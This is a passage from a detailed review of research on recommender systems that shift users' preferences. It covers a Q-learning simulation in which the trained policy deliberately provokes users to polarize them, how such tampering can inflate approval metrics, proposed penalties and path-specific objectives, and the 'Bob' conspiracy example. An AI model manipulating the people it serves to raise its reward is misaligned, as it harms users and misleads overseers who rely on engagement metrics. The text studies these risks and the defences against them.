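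The hidden variable adds two important arrows. One runs from a user's opinions to the next record, because opinions affect clicks. The other runs from each recommendation to the user's later opinions, because what people read affects what they think. Together they form a path from today's article, through tomorrow's opinions and tomorrow's click, to the reward. Designers can't easily remove the first arrow by leaving clicks out of the record, because a recommender can't plan ahead without observing the results of its past choices.

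Evans and Kasirzadeh use this path to define two stages of user tampering:

- Tampering is *learnable* if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at some time step. This requires a path like the one above, and also that moving the opinions in some direction raises the expected reward.
- A recommender *exploits* tampering if and only if, in at least one situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

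The diagram alone can't establish learnability, because it doesn't show how strong an effect is. The second definition is stricter, since it requires behaviour that exists only because the user can change, but it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. By this definition, a cookery site exploits tampering if it shows easy recipes first because people who manage them go on to click on harder ones. The definition can therefore establish that a system uses its influence, but it leaves open Ammann's question about which changes are legitimate.

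### Why changing a user isn't changing the reward

The word "tampering" comes from research on agents that interfere with their own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that replaces its reward function with a version that always gives the maximum. The paper suggests that social media may already be a real case, if its algorithms are meant to serve useful content but alter users' emotions to get more likes.

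Evans and Kasirzadeh think this treats two problems with different causes as one. A click earns one point both before and after the user changes, so the reward function is intact. The change is in the user, who is part of the environment and determines how it responds to each recommendation.

The known remedies protect the reward function, which a recommender can leave unchanged while it polarizes its users. One remedy makes an agent judge future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by altering the function later. Another uses the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. For the recommender, both functions give a point per click, and a polarized user's clicks still earn those points.

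These remedies would still lack the guarantees in the reward-tampering paper if the user's opinions were treated as the reward function. Those guarantees assume that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the environment, and some also assume that it carries no information about what will happen next. Opinions meet neither condition, because they affect what people click on and help to predict it.

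*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. This targets the correct arrow in the diagram, but *Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies a gap in the remedy. Designers commonly train the prediction model on past users' clicks, so the data include those users' reactions to recommended posts. If people began to react differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's choices. The recommender would still be adapting to how it influences people, even though the diagram seemed to rule this out.

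In 2021 Evans and Kasirzadeh concluded that a media recommender that relies entirely on reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable, since a safe one couldn't take its reward from observable engagement. In the later version of their paper, they instead urge caution until someone finds a workable safeguard. They suggest serving users with a method that doesn't plan ahead, and using reinforcement learning only for the interests of other parties, such as content creators. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating, before deployment, the preference shifts a recommender would induce and optimizing against the harmful ones.

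### Thirty recommendations

Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender to find out whether it would exploit tampering in practice. It makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point for each click. Three click probabilities describe each user, one for each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. They trained the recommender on five users: strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right.

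The recommender can change a user only by showing them posts from the other side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and no click probability can exceed 0.75. Evans and Kasirzadeh took the idea from research which found that showing people the other side's views on social media can push them further towards their own.

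They trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every combination of record and action, and then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each user. For the four partisan users, the policy had three phases. With a left-wing user it went as follows:

1. For roughly the first quarter, it showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the clicks revealed what sort of user this was.
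2. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them.
3. For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing posts to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

The policy treated right-wing users the same way, with the directions reversed. No post could polarize the centrist user, who got recommendations in proportion to their original tastes. The three phases also appeared with four users not used in training: two with more extreme views and two who liked both wings better than the centre. The policy had therefore not simply memorized its training users.

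In the second phase, the recommender sacrifices present clicks, as Russell's argument predicts. Evans and Kasirzadeh infer exploitation from this pattern. Their definition suggests a more direct test: retrain the recommender with the polarizing effect switched off and compare the two policies. But the inference looks safe, because without the effect there would be no reason to keep showing right-wing posts to someone whose clicks had already marked them as left-wing.

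### When provocation pays

The published numbers are enough to work out why the policy took this form. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. On average, it also raises the probability of a click on every later left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.4 × 1.055 = 0.422, a gain of 0.022 expected clicks per post. Since 0.3 ÷ 0.022 is about 13.6, the provocation increases total expected clicks if at least 14 more left-wing posts follow.

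A user clicks on their own side's posts with probability *a* and on the other side's with probability *b*, and each provocation multiplies *a* by *p*. As long as *a* stays below the cap, one provocation raises the expected total number of clicks if more than (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a*(*p* − 1)) posts follow it. The table uses the average *p* of 1.055. For users on the right, the sides are reversed.

| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts | Later posts needed for one provocation to pay |
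|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 14 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 13 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | never pays |
| Extreme left (not in training) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 17 |
| Left anti-centrist (not in training) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 8 |

The cheapest people to provoke are those who already read the other side fairly often, since the recommender loses fewer clicks in the process.

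The same arithmetic gives the best number of provocations. Suppose the first eight posts have identified the strong left user, which leaves 22. If the recommender shows *k* right-wing posts and then 22 − *k* left-wing ones, the expected number of clicks is 0.1*k* + (22 − *k*) × 0.4 × 1.055^*k*. This is 8.80 for *k* = 0, 9.42 for *k* = 6, 9.43 for *k* = 7 and 9.39 for *k* = 8. The best plan is seven right-wing posts followed by fifteen left-wing ones. This is very close to what the trained policy did, which was to make a quarter of the 30 posts provocations and half of them left-wing posts.

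The gain is small, about 0.6 of a click or 7%, and it depends heavily on the size of the effect. If each provocation raised the probability by only 1%, the bottom of the simulated range, the recommender would need more than 75 later posts to make up for the lost clicks, so a series of 30 would be too short. Below about 2.6%, provoking the strong left user doesn't increase total clicks in this simulation, and by the paper's first definition tampering with that user isn't learnable.

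But a real feed is much longer than 30 posts. If each provocation had an effect of just 0.1% and the effect lasted, the gain would make up for the loss after about 750 posts. Someone who sees a few hundred posts a day would see that many within a week. So an effect far too small to matter in the simulation could still create an incentive to provoke users on a real platform, provided that the recommender's horizon is long enough and training can detect the effect among everything else that affects clicks.

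### What the simulation leaves out

Evans and Kasirzadeh built the polarizing effect into their simulation, and they say that it simplifies the research behind it. Their simulated users never find the other side persuasive, never calm down and never leave, even after seven posts in a row that they mostly ignore. On a real site, a 7% gain could disappear if a few bored or irritated users closed the app. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find and use such an effect when it exists. Measuring its strength in real readers would require experiments on real feeds.

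The result also fits Russell's wording imperfectly. After seven provocations, the strong left user clicks on about 58% of left-wing posts, up from 40%, but these clicks are no easier to predict, because 58% is closer than 40% to an even chance. Krueger's news site, where the recommender was scored on its accuracy, is a better model of users becoming predictable.

Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the trained policy with a crude baseline, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate so far. The baseline earned similar rewards, which they find worrying because training consistently arrived at the tampering policy even though other policies would have done about as well.

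But the baseline polarizes people too. About a third of its random posts come from the side opposed to the user's, and these raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.40 to about 0.48. If the baseline then always settles on the left-wing source, it would average about 11.7 clicks over the whole series, compared with 10 if posts had no effect on the user. (The trained policy would average about 11.4, assuming that half of its eight profiling posts are left-wing and half are centrist.) Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the baseline may make a few polarizing recommendations by chance, but the effect of these is larger than that suggests. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well a recommender would do if it left its users' opinions alone.

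Evans and Kasirzadeh chose tabular Q-learning because it provably converges on the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the record contains everything about the past that matters for the next click. The example of Alice and Bob shows that it doesn't, which suggests that the trained policy wasn't the best available.

### Signals nobody measured

The simulation records only clicks. In an appendix, Evans and Kasirzadeh extend the diagram to a recommender that is also rewarded for the time users spend on an article. Reading time depends on a second set of hidden opinions, which they think is very likely to be correlated with the first. Recommendations affect both sets.

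The same reasoning applies to any other signal that depends on those opinions. Seven provocations raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 45%. If thumbs-up ratings, minutes of reading and "yes" answers to "Would you like more posts like this?" are all proportional to the same underlying partisanship, they will also rise by 45%, even if the recommender isn't rewarded for them. A company that checked its click data against approval and stated preferences would find that they agreed, but only because the same shift in partisanship had raised all of them.

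Rewarding a different signal may not help either. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that lacking an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. A recommender rewarded for reading time instead of clicks would have much the same incentive to show a left-wing user right-wing posts.

Mood might not improve along with the other measures. Someone who has become more partisan may click more and feel angrier, and that drop in mood would be a useful warning. The simulated users have no moods, so the experiment can't test whether this would happen.

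A dip in clicks before the rise would be another clue. During the provocation phase, the strong left user clicks on about one post in ten, and ratings would presumably be poor too. A chart of each stretch of posts would show the dip, but a comparison of the first few posts with the last few would show only the rise. A recommender that was trying out unfamiliar topics could also cause a dip. To tell the two apart, a platform could randomly vary how many opposing posts its left-wing users see early on, then show them all the same left-wing posts. In the simulation, users who had seen seven opposing posts would click on 58% of those left-wing posts, compared with 40% for users who had seen none.

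## Measuring and penalizing preference shifts before deployment

An experiment on live users can reveal a preference shift only after it has happened to some of them. Carroll and colleagues want platforms to estimate the shift while they are still choosing which recommender to release. A platform would train a model of its users on their past choices and use it to simulate how a new recommender would change their preferences. During training, it would penalize the recommender for the difference between the simulated changes and changes the platform considers safe.

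### Inferring preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues represent an item as a list of numbers, the vector *x*, and a user's preferences at time *t* as a vector *u*ₜ of the same length. The user's engagement with the item is *u*ₜᵀ*x*, the sum of the products of the matching numbers. If the first number stands for politics and the second for cooking, a user with preferences (0.6, 0.8) has an engagement of 0.6 with a purely political item, (1, 0), and 0.8 with a pure cooking item, (0, 1). If the user's preferences then shift to (1, 0), engagement with the political item rises to 1, which counts as an improvement under this formula whatever caused the shift.

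A platform can record which items it offered and which one the user picked, but not the preferences behind the pick. To infer them, Carroll and colleagues assume they know the choice model, the rule that turns preferences into choices. In their model, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to the item's share of the feed multiplied by e^(β*u*ᵀ*x*), where *u*ᵀ*x* is the item's engagement value for that user. A higher β means the user follows their preferences more consistently. Given two equally common items with engagement values of 1 and −1, a user with β = 1 picks the first about 7 times as often as the second, while a user with β = 4 picks it about 3,000 times as often.

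A neural network takes the history of offers and picks and outputs probabilities for the user's current preferences. The choice model converts these into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network to make the real picks more probable. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the platform has it produce a feed, simulates the user's pick, adds both to the history and repeats. The average of many runs shows how users' preferences are likely to change.

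The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, which a forecast starting today would miss. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate a user's original preferences from their later choices. A third network starts from those preferences and simulates what would have happened under a different recommender.

### Two references for a safe shift

The forecast alone doesn't show whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues name some developments in preferences they trust and treat anything far from these as a reason to investigate, without trying to define bad shifts.

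Carroll and colleagues' first safe reference is the user's initial preferences, *u*₀. They call this very crude, since it makes every change suspicious, including learning to love opera. Their second is how the user's preferences would have developed "naturally", ideally if the user could see and take in everything available. Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers substitute one whose recommender picks at random from all available content.

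To measure the distance from a reference, they take the items that the user picks under the new recommender and value them twice, once by the user's current preferences and once by the safe ones. The distance is the first value minus the second, added up over time. The penalized objective subtracts a multiple of each distance from engagement:

engagement − ν₁ × (engagement − value by initial preferences) − ν₂ × (engagement − value by random-feed preferences)

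If ν₁ and ν₂ are both 1/3, the objective simplifies to one third of the sum of the three values. Carroll and colleagues maximize the plain sum in their experiment, which is equivalent. One third of the recommender's score still depends on what users think of the items now, while two thirds depends on what they would have thought of the same items if they had stayed as they were or had seen a random feed.

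### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody has a true record of real people's preferences to check the estimates against. Preferences and items are points on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and an item, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposites.

The users start at around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. How consistently they choose depends on where they are on the circle, with peaks of β = 1 at 80° and β = 4 at 270°. Given an evenly mixed feed, a user at 80° would pick items with an average engagement of about 0.45, compared with about 0.86 for a user at 270°. Both regions attract users, but a recommender gains more by moving them to 270°, even though 80° is much closer to where they started.

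The users expect future feeds to exaggerate the present one, so someone whose feed is two-thirds sport and one-third news expects it to become eight-ninths sport. They then tend to adopt preferences that the expected feed would satisfy, rather like Elster's fox.

In a simplified example of the penalty, a user's preferences start at 130° and would have drifted to 80° with a random feed. If a recommender moves them to 270° and supplies items at 270°, each item scores 1 by current preferences, −0.77 by initial preferences and −0.98 by the preferences the random feed would have produced, for a total of −0.75. If it leaves them at 130° and supplies items there, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

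### Results with full knowledge of the users

Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with full knowledge of how those users change. Each figure in the table is a total over a series of recommendations, averaged over 1,000 series.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
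| Myopic, unpenalized | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalized | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender has the highest engagement and the lowest sum. It concentrated users in one small region, far from where they began. The −0.08 means that the items users ended up picking were worth nothing on balance by their original preferences. The items were slightly worse than nothing by the preferences users would have had with a random feed. A platform that tracked only engagement would release this recommender. Asking users for ratings wouldn't help if they rated items by their new preferences.

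The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon reduced the shift without preventing it.

The penalized long-horizon recommender has the highest sum, as expected, since Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximize that sum. Better evidence is that its users stayed visibly closer to both references. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as slightly lower, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%. Few companies would give up that much engagement voluntarily, although the size of the loss depends on how much engagement a recommender can gain in the simulation by shifting users' preferences.

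In the last row, the "distance" from users' initial preferences is negative (−0.93) because the items they picked suited those preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The penalty then becomes a bonus, so a recommender can earn reward by steering people back to tastes they are growing out of. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that works to keep preferences static, and they include the random-feed term partly to balance this.

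### Results with a learned model of the users

A real platform would have only its own model of its users. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained such a model on simulated records of 7,500 users making ten choices each, and checked it on records of another 2,500. They then trained new long-horizon recommenders on the model's simulated choices. The next table compares the model's estimated scores for these recommenders with their true scores.

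| Score | Unpenalized, estimated | Unpenalized, true | Penalized, estimated | Penalized, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| By initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| By random-feed preferences | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, and the penalized one did nearly as well as if it had trained on the users themselves. The correct ranking is encouraging for a platform that only needs to pick the better of two candidates.

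But the model estimated the unpenalized recommender's total score at more than twice its true value. Its estimate of engagement was almost exactly right. Nearly all of the error came from the comparison with a random feed, where it estimated a positive score when the true score was negative. A platform that rejected any recommender with a negative estimate on that comparison would have approved this one. Platforms can check engagement against real behaviour more easily than the other two scores, so a successful check could give them false confidence in those estimates.

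One possible explanation is that the recommender found and exploited errors in the model it trained on. That can't be the full explanation, because the model also overrated the unpenalized recommender that had trained directly on the users, rating it 8.91 when the true value was 6.33. The training records may be part of the problem, since they came from older recommenders that chose topics largely at random and so probably contained few cases of a user being pushed in one direction for long.

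### A known choice model and a random feed

The procedure depends on the choice model, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. Someone who keeps picking cookery videos may love cooking, or may like it mildly and choose very consistently. Carroll and colleagues gave their network a choice model with the wrong values of β. The network still estimated preferences nearly as well as exact calculation did, but its predictions of choices got worse, which would warn a platform that something was wrong. Larger errors in β reduced accuracy further.

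They also used one choice rule for everybody. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, compared 14 simple choice rules with the film ratings of 2,461 real people over two years. With one common recommendation algorithm, no rule was the best fit for more than 25.8% of users. But several rules had almost the same average fit, so using a single rule is less of a problem than that figure suggests. With another algorithm, giving each user their own best rule improved the fit only from 0.873 to 0.878, where the maximum is 1. The rules mostly concern an item's position in a list, so this comparison doesn't test Carroll's formula itself.

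The random feed is harder to defend as a stand-in for having no recommender. Without one, people would search, ask friends or do something else. A random selection from everything on a video site would bore most of them, and many would leave, but Carroll's simulated users have to pick something from every feed. A random feed also depends on what creators upload, so if they have spent years making whatever the old recommender promoted, the "natural" course will include some of that recommender's influence.

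Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that even a perfect forecast of life without the recommender wouldn't show which changes people welcome. Their paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, concerns people's preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to enjoy mushroom recipes would move him away from both of Carroll's references, and he would be pleased. Someone who enjoys a film as a guilty pleasure might object to a much smaller shift.

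Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classification warns viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. This would help in many everyday cases, but they concede that a recommender might first change users' meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer, as the enriched drug changed Ruth's.

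### Taking the user's preferences out of the objective

A penalty discourages a system from shifting users' preferences but leaves the incentive to do so in the objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to remove that incentive. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and their example is political beliefs. Their approach requires designers to decide what counts as delicate, but not which beliefs users should have.

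The designer excludes the causal path from posts through the user's preferences to later clicks by deleting the diagram's arrows from the recommender's action to those preferences. The designer then sets the preferences to what they would have been under some default action, and scores each possible action by the clicks it would get with those preferences.

In the earlier example, outrage posts got more expected clicks than gardening posts over three steps (2.3 to 1.8) because seeing one outrage post made users more likely to click on the next. If the calculation holds preferences at their starting point, three outrage posts get 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 expected clicks, so the recommender shows gardening posts.

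Carroll's penalty also values items by preferences that the recommender hasn't influenced, but the actual user still picks the items. The recommender can therefore raise its score by keeping the user's tastes unchanged. Under a path-specific objective, it gains nothing by changing or preserving those tastes.

An agent trained in this way still responds to changes that happen for other reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path. A recommender with this kind of objective would likewise serve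 whatever tastes a user had acquired, even if posts it showed earlier had accidentally produced them.

Such accidents may be common. Suppose that users clicked on outrage posts 70% of the time from the start. With preferences held fixed, three of these posts would get an expected 2.1 clicks, compared with 1.8 for gardening. The recommender would show outrage because it is already popular, and the users would change anyway. The method therefore keeps people safe only if their preferences are what the paper calls *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions, but they also recognize that the posts someone finds most interesting might be the ones that radicalize them.

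The path-specific objective slowed preference drift on Krueger's simulated news site but didn't stop it, because preferences there weren't stable. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it repeatedly showed people the same topics. The objective reduced accuracy only slightly.

The method also requires the platform to simulate how its users change. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the score directly, because that would require clicks from someone who had read the posts but still had the preferences of someone who hadn't. The errors in Carroll's learned model show how inaccurate such a simulation can be.

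### Capping the size and speed of a shift

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on influence that applies regardless of incentives. It defines divergence as the difference, at each moment, between a person's expected preferences under the system and those under a baseline policy. The sum of the divergences over time must stay within a budget, and no single divergence may exceed a maximum. Unlike Carroll's penalty, a hard limit doesn't allow enough extra engagement to make up for a large shift.

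The paper also requires that people endorse the result by their final preferences. Ruth's enriched drug would meet that requirement, since she ends up glad of her life. The cap might still rule the drug out, because it compares her preferences with those she would have had without the drug.

If a system's divergence from the baseline stays at 0.2, it uses up a budget of 5 in 25 steps. Any lasting change, even a welcome one, therefore eventually breaks the limit unless the baseline includes a similar change. The paper suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system. It also accepts that a baseline without intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences are already on a harmful course, such as an addict.

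The maximum is supposed to control the speed of change, but as written it limits only how far apart the two courses can be at any moment. If the maximum is 0.2, a system could move someone by the full 0.2 in a single step. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the divergence grows from one step to the next.

A platform would also have to apply the formula to each user separately. Suppose a recommender moves a left-wing user from −0.4 to −0.8 on a political scale and a right-wing user from 0.4 to 0.8. The average stays at 0, so a divergence calculated across both users would miss the polarization.

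*Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline, the distance measure and the sizes of both limits open, and includes no experiment.

### Tests on real data

Researchers have begun to use real data, but they have tested only parts of these proposals with it. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) looked for a compromise between clicks and exposure to harmful content. They started their simulation from real film data but used a mathematical model to generate the changes in users' interests.

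*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a randomized experiment on Netflix to test whether a model can predict what people choose to watch when their recommendations change. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows. Finding out whether users' tastes also changed would require looking at what they chose after the recommendations went back to normal.

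In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera fitted simulated users to six months of real music listening by 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 at the start, then compared the simulation with four more years of listening. The real listeners moved gradually away from their original genres, and the younger ones moved further. The simulated listeners moved too little with one recommendation algorithm and too much with another, and age had no overall effect on them.

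That simulation assumed that people keep choosing in the same way. Carroll's model learns how preferences change, so it might do better. But the real drift came from growing up, friends and everything else in the listeners' lives, so even a perfect prediction of it wouldn't show how much a recommender had caused.

A field experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, shows how hard it is to isolate that part. To reduce late-night use, between 1 and 5 a.m. a short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. During the campaign week, late-night use among viewers randomly chosen for the campaign rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

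Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos rather than creating a lasting new one. In their account, some viewers had liked such videos all along, but the recommender had rarely offered them any. The campaign produced data on this taste, and the recommender then kept serving the videos. As evidence, they cite changes in the feed's content after the campaign and differences between viewers who had previously seen more of these videos and those who had seen less.

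On this account, the recommender changed while the viewers' tastes stayed the same. But a user model trained on the same records could easily misclassify the extra celebrity viewing as a preference shift, or a real shift as a newly revealed old taste. A platform could distinguish the two by showing both groups the same feed for a while after the campaign. If the viewers who had seen the clips still picked more celebrity videos, the change in recommendations couldn't explain the difference.

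## The conspiracy example and eight ways to count changing preferences

Even if a platform knew exactly how every recommendation would change its users, it would still have to decide whether to serve their current preferences, their earlier ones, or the ones it is about to give them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes the system has this knowledge and compares eight ways of deciding.

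In the opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. It's unclear which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than encouraging good habits does. She then eats badly, feels fine about it, and sincerely says she is satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

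### A decision process that includes the person

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that assigns a number to each step.

The 2024 paper's version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers beliefs, emotions, preferences and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; θ). An action leads to a new state of the world and a new cognitive state together, with probability *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so the system can change how the person will judge its next action.

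The same step can therefore have several values. A smoker who is trying to quit may say on Monday that nobody should give him a cigarette on Friday, however much he begs, and on Friday he may disagree. His Monday and Friday reward functions assign different values to Friday's cigarette, and the model does not specify which function to use.

In practice, θ stands for whatever a good method of learning rewards would infer from the person at that moment. Such methods pick up passing moods and mistakes along with lasting preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast would rate a second one low, but few people would call that a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues don't settle which changes in θ count as changes of preference.

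### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the natural state. In the natural state, Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to showing conspiracy theories. In the influenced state, he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing conspiracy theories.

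Suppose the developers have the system maximize the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at that step. The first exposure loses 100 points, because natural Bob hates it, and every later exposure earns 100. Over *H* steps, constant exposure yields −100 + 100(*H* − 1) points and doing nothing yields 10*H*.

| Horizon in steps | Never expose Bob | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
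| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system leaves Bob alone. From three steps on, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keeps him that way. Waiting before the first exposure only shortens the profitable part, and stopping later costs 100 points. (One of the paper's appendix tables lists exposure as optimal at every horizon, which these payoffs rule out.)

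Bob's ratings would show one terrible score followed by a run of perfect ones. He would also ask for more of the same, so his stated preferences would match his approval.

### How the horizon matters

Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the person's cognitive states over time, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best-scoring policy influences the person. This definition is broader than the one in *Agent Incentives* because it includes side effects that don't raise the system's score.

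The paper's first theorem generalizes Bob's arithmetic. It concerns a person with two possible cognitive states in a finite, deterministic world, where one particular action permanently changes the person's state. Suppose some policy receives a higher long-run average rating per step after the change than any policy could without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes the sum of the person's ratings will change the person's state.

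As with the provocations in the simulated news feed, the system gives up some reward once to make the change, then gains from it at every later step. Bob's case doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, since he recovers when the exposure stops, but continuing the exposure doesn't reduce the system's reward once he likes it. The theorem applies equally to changes that people welcome.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system can't learn a ten-step plan from training episodes that last five steps. It also makes it worthwhile to use influence that works slowly or lowers reward at first, as happens for Bob between the second step and the third.

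But a longer horizon can also discourage influence, because the system then counts later losses. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets a reader's attention now but leaves them disillusioned with the site. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting reader gives 5 points to ordinary news and 6 to clickbait, while a disillusioned one gives 1 to news and 0 to clickbait. A system that counts only one step shows clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait yields at most 6 + 1 = 7 points, while news followed by clickbait yields 5 + 6 = 11. A system with a longer horizon therefore shows news until the last step. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

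Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it worthwhile for the system to build a habit that users can't easily break. Influence can also become worthwhile as the horizon grows and then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the system must commit at the start either to leaving the person alone, which earns 1 point a step, or to changing them. Changing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually going negative. Influence earns more in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and less for all others.

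### The same numbers for a welcome change

To judge a policy by a single cognitive state, we add up the values a person in that state would give to every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. Over three steps, natural Bob gives 30 points to being left alone and −300 to constant exposure, while influenced Bob gives −300 to being left alone and 300 to constant exposure. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

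The paper's second example has the same numbers as the first, in which most readers will want to side with natural Bob. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. When tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once she has exercised and feels energized, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

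Many people would side with energized Diana, though one could also call the nudges paternalistic. If it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no formula based only on payoffs and probabilities can give both answers, because those inputs are the same in both cases. The difference must lie in something else, such as the falsehood of the conspiracy theories or, as Ammann asks, how far the person steered the change.

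The paper accepts in principle that the model is incomplete and should include those facts, but doubts that designers could identify every relevant fact and obtain it from users. A general assistant or a social media feed affects people's hobbies, politics and travel plans at once, and nobody can write a separate rule for each.

### Objectives that follow the person

The system converted Bob by following the *real-time reward* rule, which scores each step as the person evaluates it at the time and adds up the scores. The rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems to be the best judge of it. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks roughly follow this rule, since each click depends on the user's preferences at the time.

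A system that maximizes real-time reward can choose an intervention even when the person would rather be left alone in every cognitive state. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their first state gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to an intervention. The intervention puts them in a second state, in which they give 25 points to being left alone and 20 to the intervention. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points, while intervening twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Intervening earns more because it moves the person into a state in which they rate both options more highly. Similarly, a company that put its customers in a generous mood would get higher ratings for good and bad service alike.

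*Final reward* scores the whole series by the person's last cognitive state. This appeals to people who trust hindsight, but it lets the system influence the preferences used to score it. A system maximizing this score exposes Bob even with a horizon of one step, because Bob, once exposed, gives the exposure 100 points. If the system had done nothing, he would have given that choice only 10.

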